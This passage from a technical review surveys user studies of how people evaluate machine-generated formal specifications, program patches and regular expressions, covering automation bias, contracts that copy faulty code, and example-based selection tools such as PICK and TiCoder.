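| specifications by people and by models, with no author named | the requirement and the readers | one kind of author's specifications are harder to judge |
| "a colleague wrote this" and "a model wrote this" | the text | the label changes the judgement |
| a specification's author and another reader | the text | having written it helps or hinders |

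A single experiment could make the first two comparisons by crossing the true author, the stated author and whether the specification is correct, which gives eight conditions. It would also show whether a machine label matters more for text that a machine wrote. The experimenters would have to deceive some participants, who might notice if a text supposedly by a colleague looked machine-written.

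As with reading aids, the experiment needs correct specifications as well as faulty ones. Otherwise, a label that only made readers more suspicious would seem to make them better reviewers.

Testing people on their own specifications is harder because they usually hand in work they believe is correct, so any remaining faults are ones they have already missed. A fair experiment would give the same specification to its author and to someone who wrote their own for the same task, so that both know the problem equally well. People who ask a model for a specification would need a separate condition, because they know what they want but didn't choose the wording.

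Writing a specification could make someone better or worse at reviewing it. Kaufman and Murali cite research showing that programmers often struggle to understand code they did not write. But authors may see what they meant to write rather than what they wrote, as Snook probably did when she read her Z specification and missed three mistakes.

Kaufman and Murali say there is comparatively little evidence on how well developers evaluate generated specifications, and their own experiment can't isolate any of these effects. Participants accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, but models wrote all the assertions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept more or fewer comparable faults in human-written ones. The difference in results between correct and incorrect assertions doesn't help either, because models wrote both.

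### Errors copied from faulty code

A model that sees the code may specify what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 programming-contest problems, using 500 correct and 903 incorrect programs, all originally written by people. Three models received each problem's description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. They wrote contracts in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against them, a check that an incorrect program should fail if the contract is faithful.

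One problem is to compute the number of cells in a growing diamond. The diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the cells next to the existing ones, so order n has 2n(n − 1) + 1 cells. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with the same formula as the return statement, and Frama-C proved it immediately. If the program had mistakenly returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives five cells for order 1, Frama-C would have proved a copied postcondition just as easily. A reviewer would have to check the contract against the problem description to see the mistake, because the contract would match the code exactly.

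For the incorrect programs, the three models produced 1,730 syntactically valid contracts, of which 185 passed verification. Wang and colleagues classify 111 of these as misled by the code and 74 as too weak to expose the fault. They classified the contracts with automated tests, and their published rule is puzzling because a contract that copied a fault exactly would accept the faulty runs and so seem to count as weak. But a human analysis of 150 contracts also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27), so misled contracts are probably more common.

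Frama-C verified only 11% of the valid contracts for incorrect programs, but this offers limited reassurance because it also verified only 31% of the contracts for correct programs (277 of 906). A pass was therefore only about three times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one. If half of a team's programs were correct, about a quarter of those that passed would be wrong.

Choosing contracts by whether they pass verification could encourage copying from the code. For correct programs, models that saw only the code produced 341 verified contracts in 1,500 attempts, compared with 277 when they also saw the description. Wang and colleagues had the models first work out the expected behaviour from the description, then revise the contract using feedback from Frama-C and a model acting as judge. The share of incorrect programs that received a faithful contract rose only from 25%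 to 29%.

These figures don't show that copying is an error typical of machines, because no people wrote contracts for comparison. A person who writes a contract by reading the code could make the same mistake. Daikon, which doesn't use a language model, also reproduces a program's faults. Researchers could test whether the error depends on the author or only on seeing the code by having both people and models write contracts with and without access to it.

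The main experiments on reviewing also leave out errors copied from the code. Kaufman and Murali, like Staats and colleagues, told participants to assume the code was right, so a condition that accurately described a bug would have counted as correct.

### Ratings without author names

In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 master's and doctoral students with training in ACSL rated human-written and machine-written specifications side by side, without being told the source of each. They reviewed 70 pairs of code and specification, covering 14 C functions with five specifications each. For each function, people wrote one reference specification, and four tools that use language models generated the others.

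Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured the intended behaviour. The table compares these ratings with the share of the reference conditions that each tool covered in a separate test.

| Source | Reference conditions covered | Helps understanding | Captures behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 16% | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 31% | 2.80 | 2.93 |
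| SpecGen | 60% | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 76% | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| People (reference) | 100% by definition | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The students clearly recognized the weakest specifications. Their ratings of SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human reference did not differ significantly, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of SpecSyn's quality. The result could also mean that the students didn't notice what the two tools had left out. Or the tools may have left out very little, since the coverage figures are averages over 50 programs with GPT-5, while the students rated only 14 functions for which every tool had managed to produce something.

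The ratings can't settle this, because nobody asked the students whether a specification was correct or what was missing from it. A reader who gives a specification 4 out of 5 might still reject it in a review. The study therefore gives no false acceptance rate for either kind of author. It also can't show the effect of labelling the author, since it named no authors. Participants had to infer the "intended" behaviour from the code. The people who wrote the reference specifications had also started from the code, so a fault in the code could have ended up in the human version as well.

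### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Automated program repair tools propose patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) tested how these patches affect people. They gave 40 computer science students four debugging tasks each, using real bugs from Java projects, with about 30 minutes per task. In one task, the student got no suggested patch. In the others, the student got the project developers' own fix, a correct machine-made fix, or a deceptive machine-made fix that passed all the project's tests without properly repairing the bug.

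| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes the tests | Patch that fails a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| deceptive, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| correct, from developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 80 because the two fixes for one bug were identical, so the researchers counted those sessions in both.)

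Given a deceptive suggestion, 27 of the 40 students submitted a wrong patch that passed the tests, even though participants rated deceptive suggestions lower than correct ones. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

Much of the harm came from students who would otherwise have submitted nothing. With deceptive suggestions, students submitted 21 more wrong patches that passed the tests and seven fewer correct patches than with no suggestion, and 12 fewer cases ended without a patch. The share of correct patches fell from 38% to 20%, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.08). The 65% reduction in success that Eladawy and colleagues report is a reduction in the odds.

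Kaufman and Murali cite this study when they suggest that developers may be biased towards accepting AI-generated specifications. The study shows that people accept plausible but wrong code. However, the students didn't know whether a person or a tool had written a suggestion, and none of them received a wrong suggestion written by a person. They also had some reason to trust the deceptive suggestions, which passed every test, although the researchers had warned them that passing the tests doesn't prove a bug is fixed. Eladawy and colleagues note that they did not test the effect of naming the source.

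*Program Repair* (2022) reports a similar weakness. Its participants spent more time on incorrect patches but were still easily misled by them.

### What a machine label does

Code reviews provide more direct evidence about authorship labels. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students decided whether to accept proposed changes to C and C++ programs. The researchers attributed the same change to a man, a woman or a machine, depending on the participant. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw the supposed author's profile for five seconds, then the change for 25 seconds.

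Participants were less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written, which is the opposite of automation bias, and they acknowledged a bias against machines. Because the labels were random, the study is much better evidence about the effect of stated authorship than one in which all the material comes from machines. But the lower acceptance rate doesn't show that participants found more faults, since they may have rejected more good changes too. People who have since become used to coding with language models, or reviewers given more than 25 seconds, might also react differently.

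Other studies of code suggest that whether people favor human or machine authorship depends on the reader and the question. According to Huang and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues found that inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, but experts were less willing to accept them. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) cites observations that people trust human-written patches more. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, found that reviewers behaved differently depending on a patch's source, yet their participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. Stated trust in a tool is different from acceptance of a particular patch, and neither measures how well someone tells good patches from bad ones.

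### An asymmetry older than language models

The case for automation bias in reviewing specifications rests mainly on how often people accept faulty machine-written text. Kaufman and Murali also cite Candrian and Scherer's work on delegating decisions, which they summarize as showing that people cede control to AI in a way they do not to other people. So such a bias is plausible.

Staats and colleagues found in 2012 that students were worse at judging incorrect invariants than correct ones, and Siu and colleagues reported the same pattern for robot specifications. Neither study used text from a language model. The comparison is imperfect because a program, Daikon, generated the invariants in the first study, and part of Siu and colleagues' result may come from their scoring. People also overlook faults in human-written specifications, as readers of Z specifications did in Snook's study.

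A simpler explanation applies to any author and doesn't assume that people trust machines more than other people. Rejecting a faulty specification for the right reason requires finding a case where it goes wrong, so a reader who doesn't think of one may accept it. Kaufman and Murali offer this difficulty as their other hypothesis, and it fits their finding that people took longer to reject incorrect assertions than to accept them. Automation bias could still add to the problem, but the available experiments give no estimate of how much, and the one by Huang and colleagues suggests that a machine label could even reduce acceptance.

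Kaufman and Murali have published their materials, so researchers could repeat the experiment, telling participants at random that either a colleague or a model wrote each assertion. To detect a rise in false acceptance from 51% to 62%, they would need about 315 judgements of incorrect assertions under each label, and more to allow for repeated answers from the same people. That is nearly twice as many such judgements as the original experiment collected, but feasible for an online study.

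## Judging concrete examples instead of formulas

Most of the experiments so far asked people to read the specification itself. Someone who can't read a formula may still know whether a particular case should be allowed, and several tools build on this.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, asked GPT-5 for a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) to check dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy. They got this:

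```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

The first bracket allows 01 to 12 and the second allows 01 to 31, so the pattern expects the month first and rejects 25-12-2025. When the researchers asked for a version that also checks whether the date exists, GPT-5 produced a much longer pattern. As printed, it has no end-of-string marker, so in an ordinary search it accepts any text that begins with 05, such as 05-99-2025. The paper presents both patterns as hard to inspect and mentions neither fault. But anyone who wanted the pattern could immediately tell that it should accept 25-12-2025 and reject 05-99-2025.

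### Voting on candidates

Prasad and colleagues' tool, PICK, uses such judgements to choose between several formulas. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the pattern in English, and a language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. PICK groups together candidates that accept exactly the same strings. It then computes strings that some of the remaining candidates accept and others reject, and shows the user two at a time.
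3. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it as unsure, which has no effect on the votes.
4. If the user accepts a string, every candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects it, every candidate that matches it gets a downvote and the others get nothing. This prevents a candidate from winning only because the user rejected its rivals' strings.
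5. PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes. It stops when one candidate is left with enough upvotes (one by default) or when none is left.

For two candidates A and B, the useful strings are those in A but not in B and those in B but not in A. If B accepts everything A does and more, the first set is empty, and PICK pairs a string from the second with one that both accept.

The paper's worked example is a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. Each cell below gives a candidate's upvotes and downvotes after the user's answer.

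| String | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| `../a/` | accept | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 (out) | 2, 0 |
| `/a` | accept | 2, 1 | 1, 2 (out) | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| `//` | reject | 2, 2 (out) | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

R4 wins after four answers, without the user having to read a pattern. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because a candidate can return if the user revises an earlier answer.

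The last answer is debatable. Linux accepts `//` as another way to write the root directory, and a user who knew this might accept the string. R1 would then remain a candidate with one downvote, R4 would get its first downvote, and PICK would have to show more strings.

PICK eliminates a candidate only after two downvotes, since people make mistakes. Each time a user misjudges a string, the right candidate gets a downvote because its classification differs from the user's. In pilot rounds where one downvote was enough, many participants eliminated every candidate. If a user misjudged 10% of strings, independently, the right candidate would survive eight strings 43% of the time under a one-downvote rule and 81% of the time under a two-downvote rule.

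### Regular expressions

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on crowdworkers who reported programming experience, with 50 people in each condition. In the control condition, participants chose one of four listed patterns, or answered that none was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups used PICK to classify strings, and only one of them could see the list of patterns. In these studies, a candidate needed four upvotes to win.

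| Task | Choosing from the list | Examples, list shown | Examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

PICK's advantage was significant in both versions for the words and the dates. For the times, it was significant only with the list hidden (p = 0.024), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the researchers' 12 comparisons. The difference for variable names was not significant.

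The wrong choices in the control group show why examples help. For the words task, 19 of the 50 chose `((a|b)b)+`, which accepts only words of even length. Seeing that it rejects "aba" would reveal the mistake. For the dates, 19 people chose a pattern that accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. The pattern swaps the long and short months, which is hard to see among the brackets but obvious from either date.

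The result for dates is less convincing than it looks. None of the four date patterns was correct, so participants got credit for eliminating them all. But PICK also eliminates every candidate when someone answers inconsistently. By a rough calculation, someone clicking at random would eliminate all four, and so be scored as correct, at least 80% of the time. On the other three tasks, random clicking would almost never lead to the right pattern, so the gain on the words task is better evidence for PICK.

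Participants may have done badly on variable names because the correct pattern and its closest rival differ only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `_` and `__`. The description allows these names, but a participant who thinks a name needs at least one letter will reject these examples and so eliminate the correct pattern. This explanation is a guess, since the paper does not discuss it.

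Showing the list made no significant difference to accuracy, although 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group thought it was or would be useful. With groups this size, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected.

Thirteen people in the control group said they regularly used regular expressions, and none of them got both the words and the dates right. Prasad and colleagues say this confirms that choosing by inspection is risky. But at the control group's overall rates, one would expect fewer than one of the 13 to get both right, so the result shows only that regular users did not clearly do better than the others.

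### Access requests and traces

An access-control policy states who may do what to which resource. One of the study's policies covered a gradebook that faculty, students and teaching assistants can view or grade. Policies are easy to misread because one person can have two roles. With PICK, the participant only has to decide about a single request, such as whether a student who is also a teaching assistant may grade a submitted assignment, and doesn't need to combine the rules.

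| Policy | Choosing from the list | Examples, list shown | Examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better on the accounting policy. On the gradebook, only the group with the list did (p = 0.043), and on the third policy neither did. Still, all six differences favour PICK, by 14 to 30 percentage points.

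In an unplanned comparison, people in each PICK group were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every policy, even though one was always correct. The accuracy figures count an empty result and a wrong policy as equally bad, but a user who ends up with no policy has to start again, whereas a wrong policy may be deployed. The figures may therefore understate PICK's value as a safeguard. Publishing how often each group accepted a wrong policy would show whether they do.

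For LTL, the researchers took three requirements from the surveys by Greenman and colleagues and used the right and wrong answers from those surveys as candidate formulas. The new participants, who did not need to know LTL, saw traces of coloured lights instead of formulas. They reached the right formula in 56.0% of cases (84 of 150). In the earlier surveys, people who had studied LTL wrote a correct formula for these requirements 43.3% and 44.0% of the time.

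Most of this lead comes from the requirement that red is on in exactly one state. Trained participants often got this wrong by allowing earlier flashes. A novice who sees red come on twice can reject the trace without knowing what F means. Novices and trained participants did not differ significantly on the other two requirements.

The comparison is uneven because the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included a correct one. The result supports using PICK to choose a formula, but it doesn't show that novices with PICK review formulas better than trained readers do. The researchers also didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the pooled figures count three answers from one person as if they came from three people.

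People who found the right LTL formula needed a median of 8 classifications with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. More candidates don't always mean more work, but longer sessions give people more chances to make mistakes. With a 10% error rate, the right candidate would survive 14 classifications only 58% of the time.

None of the three studies included a group that judged randomly chosen examples. PICK's users may have done better because the computed differences showed them the faults, or because classifying examples made them think harder about the description. The paper also doesn't report times, because crowdworkers may take breaks, so it is unclear how much extra time, if any, the greater accuracy required.

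### Approving tests for generated code

A test gives an input and its expected output as an example of what a function should do. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which uses tests to choose between programs that a language model has written. TiCoder is a small version of co-author Lahiri's proposal that people should review specifications instead of code.

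A language model writes the programs and the tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It first shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a test that two of five programs pass scores 0.67, and one that all five pass scores 0. If the user approves the test, TiCoder discards the programs that fail it, and if the user rejects the test, it discards those that pass. Unlike PICK, TiCoder eliminates a program after a single answer that conflicts with the program's behavior.

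Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities took part in the user study. Each had three tasks. Each task came with five generated programs, and only one was correct. In the control version, participants saw all five programs. In the second version, they first approved or rejected two tests, and in the third they supplied the expected outputs themselves.

| Version | Found the correct program | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
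|---|---|---|---|
| no tests | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| approve or reject tests | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| supply the outputs | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.001), while supplying outputs did not. Both versions significantly reduced the workload that participants reported, but the differences in time were not significant.

The design should have given 15 sessions with each version, but the published averages fit 15, 13 and 17. The accuracy figures would then be 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17. A simple test on the first two gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the benefit is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests. Participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to read. The tool is meant to narrow the choice in this way, but the study doesn't show that people became better at reading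 code.

In one task, participants did better when they were shown the answer than when they had to supply it. The function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 approved it, but when participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the mistake if the tool had suggested 3. Participants did reject wrong tests in another task, where a function for lowercase text supposedly accepted "Hello_world", but a capital letter is easier to spot than a missing 0.

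One wrong answer about a test eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip tests. Their larger evaluation avoids the problem by simulating a user who is always right. They report that five answers from this user raised the share of correct first suggestions by about 46 percentage points on average, but the gains in their results table average about 33. Either number is an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

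### Which examples to show

The modelling language Alloy comes with a tool that searches for examples of what a specification allows. Users look at diagrams of these examples to check whether the specification means what they intended. The tool can produce many examples, and researchers have proposed showing the smallest ones first because they contain nothing unnecessary.

In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested this in a course at Brown University. Students had specified a scheme that frees a memory cell once nothing refers to it. The scheme never frees cells that refer to each other in a loop, even when the program can no longer reach them. The students had to add a condition that rules out such loops. One group saw the smallest counterexamples and the other the largest.

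The smallest loop is a cell that refers to itself. Of the 35 students who saw the smallest counterexamples, 28 went back to ordinary Alloy. Of the remaining seven, three banned all loops and three banned only cells that refer to themselves. In the other group, 10 of 25 students went back to ordinary Alloy. Of the remaining 15, two banned all loops and five banned only self-references. So many students switched back that the study can't show which kind of example is better, but it does show that people can generalize wrongly from a correct example. Crowdsourced studies in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

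Danas and colleagues also compared two ways of highlighting the rules that exclude a case. An unsatisfiable core is a set of rules that can't all hold together with the case. Provenance marks only the rules that force a fact in one particular example. Crowdworkers who read the specifications in English named the responsible rule more often with provenance than with an unsatisfiable core (54% versus 18% for an address book, and 73% versus 43% for a gradebook). Provenance highlighted only one rule for the address book, but 46% of the crowdworkers who saw it named a different rule.

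Students working on a different specification did no better with provenance. Six of the 35 who saw provenance chose a repair that broke an earlier part of the exercise, compared with none of the 28 who saw the core. The researchers suspect that the core's extra highlight reminded students of a rule their repair could not break.

Examples of forbidden behaviour may be more useful than extra examples of permitted behaviour. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which participants worked out hidden rules from diagrams, such as "exactly two imaginary creatures must be eating". Showing several permitted cases at once had no clear effect, but showing cases that broke a rule helped somewhat. When participants thought aloud, they used a forbidden case to guess a rule and then checked the guess against the permitted ones.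 This supports PICK's practice of showing cases that only some candidates accept, though nobody has tested whether PICK's pairs work better than single cases.

### What examples can miss

PICK compares the candidates only with each other, so it may not reveal a fault they all share. For example, the candidates could be two of the date patterns in the study. One allows 30 days in every month except February, and the other swaps the 30-day and 31-day months. They differ only on the 31st of April, June, September and November, which the second pattern accepts. A user who correctly rejects two of these dates eliminates the second pattern. If the user then accepts enough ordinary dates, PICK will select the first pattern, which wrongly rejects 31 January, even though the user answered every question correctly.

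The other two candidates in the study made this less likely, because one of them accepts any date with the right number of digits. A varied set of candidates therefore matters as much as the user's care. PICK can take candidates from different language models, or create them by building known misconceptions into a formula. It can also keep showing strings after only one candidate is left, but then it has no rival pattern to guide it towards likely mistakes, and a string chosen only because the candidate rejects it may be nonsense from which the user learns nothing.

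People also misjudge examples. Danas and colleagues had crowdworkers classify cases as allowed or forbidden under plain-English rules before the main task. The forbidden cases satisfied every rule except the latest. For the address book, 40% of the workers had a weighted score below 55%, hardly better than guessing, although some of them may not have been trying. Acceptance bias can also affect judgments of examples. Someone who accepts every string PICK shows will eliminate the strict candidates and tend to be left with the most permissive one, which is likely to be too weak.

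The method also needs a language in which a computer can find differences between candidate formulas. PICK requires software that can negate and combine formulas, decide whether two are equivalent, and generate cases that satisfy them. Regular expressions and LTL meet these conditions, and access-control policies do if the software limits the number of people and resources it considers. No algorithm can always decide whether two programs in a general-purpose language such as Python behave the same, so TiCoder depends on the model happening to write a test that two programs handle differently.

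Contracts fall in between. The two postconditions for the earlier `Withdraw` method, `0 <= rest <= balance` and `rest == balance - amount`, use only simple arithmetic, so a solver can easily find a case on which they differ. One such case is a balance of 100 that is still 100 after a withdrawal of 30, which a bank customer would recognize as wrong. But full contracts often make claims about every element of a list or use recursive functions, and no method is guaranteed to find a difference between two such contracts or to prove that there is none.

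A computed difference between two specifications helps only if people can judge it. Access requests stay short however long the policy is, and two or three states are often enough to distinguish LTL formulas. Database queries are harder to judge because the user has to compare a query's result with the tables it came from. Prasad and colleagues cite APEL, a system that asks users to judge such results. Its developers found that people struggled with totals and similar calculations even on small databases.
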